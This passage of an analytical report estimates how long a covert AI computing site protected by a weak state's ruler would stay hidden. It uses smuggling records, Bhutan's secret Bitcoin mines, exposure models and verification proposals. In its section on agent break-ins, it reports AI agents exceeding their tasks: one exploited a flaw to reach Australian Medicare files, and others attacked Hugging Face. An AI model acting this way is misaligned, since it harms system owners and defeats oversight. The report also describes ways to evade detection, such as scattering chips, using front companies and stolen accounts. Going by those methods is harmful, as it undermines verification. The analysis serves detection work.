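C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that tracks illicit networks, searched public records for the same trade. In September it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled these chips into much larger contracts.

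These total about $15 million, less than 1% of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Trade records can prove that a particular shipment happened, but they appear to miss most of the volume. Investigators of a hosted site would have even less to search if the host country did not publish its customs data.

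C4ADS also examined who owns Megaspeed and described a web of owners who "may have ties" to China, but it did not establish those ties. Megaspeed had bought $4.6 billion of hardware and was already under American scrutiny, yet outsiders could not say with confidence who was behind it. A buyer of $250 million of chips would probably get less attention.

### Bitcoin mines in the Himalayas

Bhutan, a small kingdom between India and China, shows how long large computing sites can go unnoticed. Its state investment fund, Druk Holding and Investments, used the country's hydroelectric power to mine Bitcoin, which means earning the currency by running calculations on computers. Like an AI site, the mines needed imported computers, a lot of electricity and cooling. This was not a capture arrangement, because the fund was working for the state and there is no sign that an outsider had bought the rulers'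 protection.

The mines were discovered because two foreign companies that lent digital currencies, BlockFi and Celsius, went bankrupt and their transaction records became public. According to The Bhutanese's *DHI confirms that it is mining Digital Assets*, *Forbes* found the Bhutanese fund among their clients and reported in April 2023 that it had borrowed millions of dollars in digital assets. The fund then admitted to mining.

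Nobody has published a firm starting date for Bhutan's bitcoin mining. Kitco News' *Tiny Bhutan may already be a massive Bitcoin whale* (2023) says the mining dates back as far as 2017. Blockworks' *Bhutan Has Mined Bitcoin Since It Was Worth $5K* reports that the fund began mining when a bitcoin cost about $5,000, which suggests April 2019 or March 2020. ForkLog's *Forbes reveals the locations of Bhutan’s bitcoin farms* says the project stayed secret for four years. The mining therefore went unreported for at least three years, and possibly about six.

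*Forbes* located four of Bhutan's mines that November, seven months after its first story. It used satellite images, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023), and sources who knew about the investments, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *Bhutan runs secret state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities in remote mountainous region*. The images showed long rectangular units with cooling systems, and power lines running to them from hydroelectric plants. One mine was near the Dochula Pass.

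There had been other clues. *Inside Bhutan's secretive Bitcoin mining operation*, published by the cryptocurrency price tracker CoinMarketCap, says the finance ministry never explained what $142 million worth of imported computers were for. ForkLog reports that mining had turned Bhutan into a net importer of electricity despite its hydroelectric plants. Someone who combined these facts could have guessed what was happening, but few people outside Bhutan had any reason to study its import statistics.

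An AI site of the same size would be harder to hide in some ways, because governments and researchers watch the market for AI chips closely. Much of this scrutiny was prompted by American export controls, which were not aimed at Bitcoin machines. But the lenders' records named the mines' owner before anyone had found the mines, while investigators who found a hosted AI site from its cooling towers would still have to work out whose it was.

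## How soon and how reliably a hosted AI operation would be exposed

An AI site in the invented country would probably be exposed piece by piece, as the airfield in Chad and Bhutan's Bitcoin mines were, so any estimate of the delay before exposure has to be for a particular piece.

Outsiders might notice the building behind the port fence, work out who controls the computers inside, or prove that the president took something in return for protecting the site. Noticing the building would give a foreign regulator little to act on, since plenty of governments want a data centre. Once the regulator knows who controls the computers, chip suppliers can refuse that person's orders and banks can freeze the money, even if nobody proves the bribe. Proof of the bribe matters more to prosecutors and to the president's rivals at home.

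### A model with two unknown numbers

Let q be the share of deals that never come out, and h the yearly rate at which the others do. The share of all deals exposed by year t is then:

P(t) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−ht))

Deals that will eventually come out do so at a constant rate, so one that has stayed hidden for five years is as likely to come out in its sixth year as a new one is in its first.

h is easier to understand as a median delay, the time by which half of the deals that ever come out have done so. h equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median in years. A median of three years makes h about 0.231, so 21% of deals come out within a year if every deal eventually comes out (q = 0). Under the same assumption, a median of nine months makes h about 0.924, and 60% come out within a year.

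If instead a third of deals never come out, the one-year figures fall to 14% and 40%. Outsiders then take twice as long to learn of half of all deals, six years or eighteen months, because that half is now three-quarters of the deals that ever come out.

Among the earlier cases, outsiders learned of the airfield in Chad, the Ethiopian camp, the scam centre and Wagner's guards after a median of about eight months. For the payments in Guinea, Congo, Mozambique and the Marshall Islands, the median was six years and three months.

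| Median delay | Known within 1 year, q = 0 | Known within 1 year, q = 1/3 | Known within 5 years, q = 0 | Known within 5 years, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (activity on the ground) | 65% | 43% | 99% | 66% |
| 9 months (assumed) | 60% | 40% | 99% | 66% |
| 3 years (assumed) | 21% | 14% | 69% | 46% |
| 6 years 3 months (secret payments) | 10% | 7% | 43% | 28% |

These figures show only what follows from the assumed numbers and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured q for deals like these. If q were two-thirds, roughly the share of American corporate fraud that Dyck and colleagues think goes undetected, every figure in the q = 1/3 columns would halve. The medians from the cases are probably too short, because they leave out deals that are still secret.

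The constant rate of exposure is doubtful too, since exposure followed a change of president in Guinea and a debt crisis in Mozambique. A ruler who has just won an election and has no debts probably faces a lower risk for several years, but the model assumes the same risk every year. With the six-year median, it also implies that about 36% of secret payments are exposed within four years, and none of the four were. That would happen about one time in six even if the model were right, so it is only slight evidence against the model.

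The model can also help an analyst judge how much a lack of reports should lower a suspicion. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular ruler is hosting a hidden site, and three years pass without any report of it. With an eight-month median and q = 1/3, a real site would stay unnoticed that long about 36% of the time, so the estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%. For a suspected secret payment, with the six-year median, it should fall only to about 8%. Both calculations assume that somebody is looking, so the estimate should fall less in a country that no reporter or satellite analyst is watching.

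### Fifty people with a secret

Another approach is to count the people who could talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did this to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not have lasted. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, the probability that it is out by year t is:

L(t) = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

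Like P(t), this is memoryless, a term used in Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Years of successful secrecy do not change the odds of exposure in the next year. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to the original paper affects only groups whose size changes over time.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and flawed forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and spread that chance over everyone who might have known. PRISM lasted about six years at an agency with 30,000 staff, which gives roughly 4 chances in a million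 per person per year. The FBI scandal also took six years to come out, but Grimes counted only 500 people, which gives about 245 in a million.

For a deal with 50 insiders, the lower rate implies a 0.2% chance of exposure within ten years and a median delay of about 3,400 years. The higher rate implies an 11% chance and a median of 57 years. In the case table, the longest measured delay was under nine years.

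Much of the mismatch comes from how Grimes counted insiders. He deliberately used whole workforces, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, although most of those employees probably knew nothing. He notes that only 28 FBI analysts were involved in the misleading hair evidence, but he used 500 because the whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, had exposed problems across the whole forensic department. Using 28 instead raises p to about 4,400 in a million and cuts the median time to exposure for 50 insiders from 57 years to three and a half.

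Grimes also left out exposure by outsiders, who found the flights into Chad and the arms shipments to Liberia. He gave every insider the same small chance of talking, but Mamadie Touré had far stronger reasons to talk than an average employee, first because she felt cheated and later because the FBI was investigating her.

Grimes overstated the risk of exposure in one respect, by assuming that any leak ends the secret. Aboubacar Bah's threat to sue BSGR stayed private, and the Congolese bank auditor's emails took more than three years to reach the public. Whitehurst sent hundreds of letters to his superiors before the FBI scandal broke. Grimes also accepts that his estimate of p might be too high because he based it on exposed conspiracies, though he thinks he more than compensated by erring high on the number of people involved.

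### Break-ins by AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In 2026, several accessed other people's systems without authorisation, and the published dates show how long the intrusions took to discover.

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began. On 20 July, nine days after it began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

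An earlier break-in took much longer to find. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that when the agent could not get the figures in the normal way, it used a security flaw to reach internal files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but no individual patient records. OpenAI found the break-in in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it emailed the agency that runs the service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian* and others, says the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency did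 not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent that email. So the 84 days may be a poor guide to how long such a break-in usually stays hidden, and without OpenAI's review this one might have belonged in q.

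India had similar cases. On 15 October its computer emergency response team warned that AI developers' agents had exceeded their assigned tasks and read Indian organisations' business records. None of those organisations had detected the access, according to *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The AI companies reported it after reviewing their own records.

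Perplexity, an AI search company, has disclosed a newer attack that had no cooperative operator behind it. The attacker's agent opened its first accounts between 24 and 28 October, and Perplexity's software flagged the activity on 2 November, five to nine days later. The agent was easy to notice because it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It failed at Perplexity, but The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained cloud credentials elsewhere. The attacker aimed to run two of the newest AI models through Amazon's cloud on somebody else's account. Investigators found a server holding more than 10,000 of the attacker's files, but its address does not show who chose the targets.

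These cases are favourable for discovering a hidden operation. OpenAI had logs of what its agents did, and its reputation would have suffered if someone else had found the break-ins first. It has told more than 100 organisations about such incidents. It says it is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 processors. Some operators also have a legal duty to report. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a Spanish investigation of a breach that the data-protection agency learned of through such a report. Australia is only considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

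The tenant of a protected building would have the same kind of logs but a strong motive to delete them, and any local regulator would answer to the president. The tenant might also never break into anyone's systems. If it only trained a banned model in secret, there would be no victim to notice anything like the 48,000 requests.

### What a major power could hide

The best-known estimate of how much computing power a government could conceal comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to keep nearly all their AI chips in data centres that the other side can inspect. The group estimated that if China spent the year before the deal diverting chips, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous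 evidence. This range is an 80% interval and assumes both governments are competent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and use the chipmakers' customer records to find the rest.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a covert Chinese project succeeding at less than 10%, counting a project as successful only if it stays undetected and also progresses fast enough to win the AI race. A project could stay hidden for years and still fail because it had too few chips. An outside actor who wanted to automate fraud in a weak state would not need to win that race, so the figure is not an estimate of his chance of staying hidden.

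The estimate of hidden chips also applies poorly here, partly because a single site could be much smaller than the estimated total. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Even the low end of the range, 0.1%, would be 200,000, or twenty sites of 10,000 each. Inspectors could account for China's chips well enough to satisfy Washington and still miss a 10,000-chip site elsewhere.

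The scenario also assumes a great deal of help that investigators don't have. In it, an agreement puts auditors in the chip factories, and two powerful governments each want to catch the other cheating. No such agreement exists, and few intelligence agencies are likely to spend as much effort on a small coastal country as on China. Astral Codex Ten says other countries' participation isn't strictly necessary because none of them can do much with AI. That may be true of building the most powerful systems, but people running a hosted operation would exploit the lack of attention to such countries.

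In some ways, a hosted operation would be easier to find in a weak state than in China, which makes AI chips and has a huge number of industrial sites to hide them among. A weak state has to import every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the world has only about 500 data centres above 10 MW. In a country that has never had one, a large new site would stand out to anyone who looked.

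### How an AI site would differ from a mine

Outsiders should notice a large AI site about as quickly as they noticed the airfield or the guards, if they have any reason to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the public statements and private records of companies that equip data centres, which would help because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. The president has no power over records held abroad, such as those of a foreign transformer manufacturer, even though he can silence his own customs officers.

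Electricity use is a good clue for now, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring both power grids and private generators. But it also reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues for five years, a site could do the work of today's 10 MW building on about 1 MW and be much harder to spot from above. The operator could also split the chips between several buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that small scattered sites would be hard to find with inspections and aerial images, although tracking chips from the factory might still work.

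Finding out who controls the computers would probably take longer than finding out who controlled Wagner's guards. A registered cloud company with a few real customers would make a plausible front, and fewer people might know it was one, since software could do much of the bookkeeping and correspondence. Grimes's formula has faults, but it is useful here because with so few insiders the risk of a leak is nearly proportional to their number. At the leak rate based on the 28 FBI analysts, cutting the insiders from 50 to 10 raises the median time before a leak from three and a half years to about 16.

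The eight-month median doesn't apply if the operator rents computing abroad, because there is no building for anyone to notice. The provider could quickly identify the customer from its records once somebody had a reason to ask. If the operator used stolen accounts, like those the Perplexity attacker wanted, the records would lead first to the wrong person.

The bargain with the president would change much less. He would still want money, and he would still need someone to hold the shell company for him and a bank to open the account. These people could quarrel or lose power, as happened in Guinea. Six years is therefore a better guess than eight months for the first solid report of a payment, and proof in court could take longer.

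Local rivals might shorten the time to exposure. An opposition politician could ask why a fenced building has electricity during a blackout without understanding AI, and if she won the next election she would get the ministries' files. AI-assisted search could then help people read those files sooner. OpenAI's review shows what a very large search costs, but a leak from one bank would be far smaller, and a newsroom could probably afford to search it. Somebody would still have to leak, publish or hand over the records first.

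The president's protection would slow all of this. He can refuse to admit inspectors, describe the building as a government data centre and prosecute anyone who contradicts him. A powerful foreign ally could keep the Security Council from appointing a panel. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programmes and other incentives to expose hidden data centres. A court in Kinshasa sentenced two bank whistleblowers to death, so a technician at the port would probably need a foreign visa as well as a reward.
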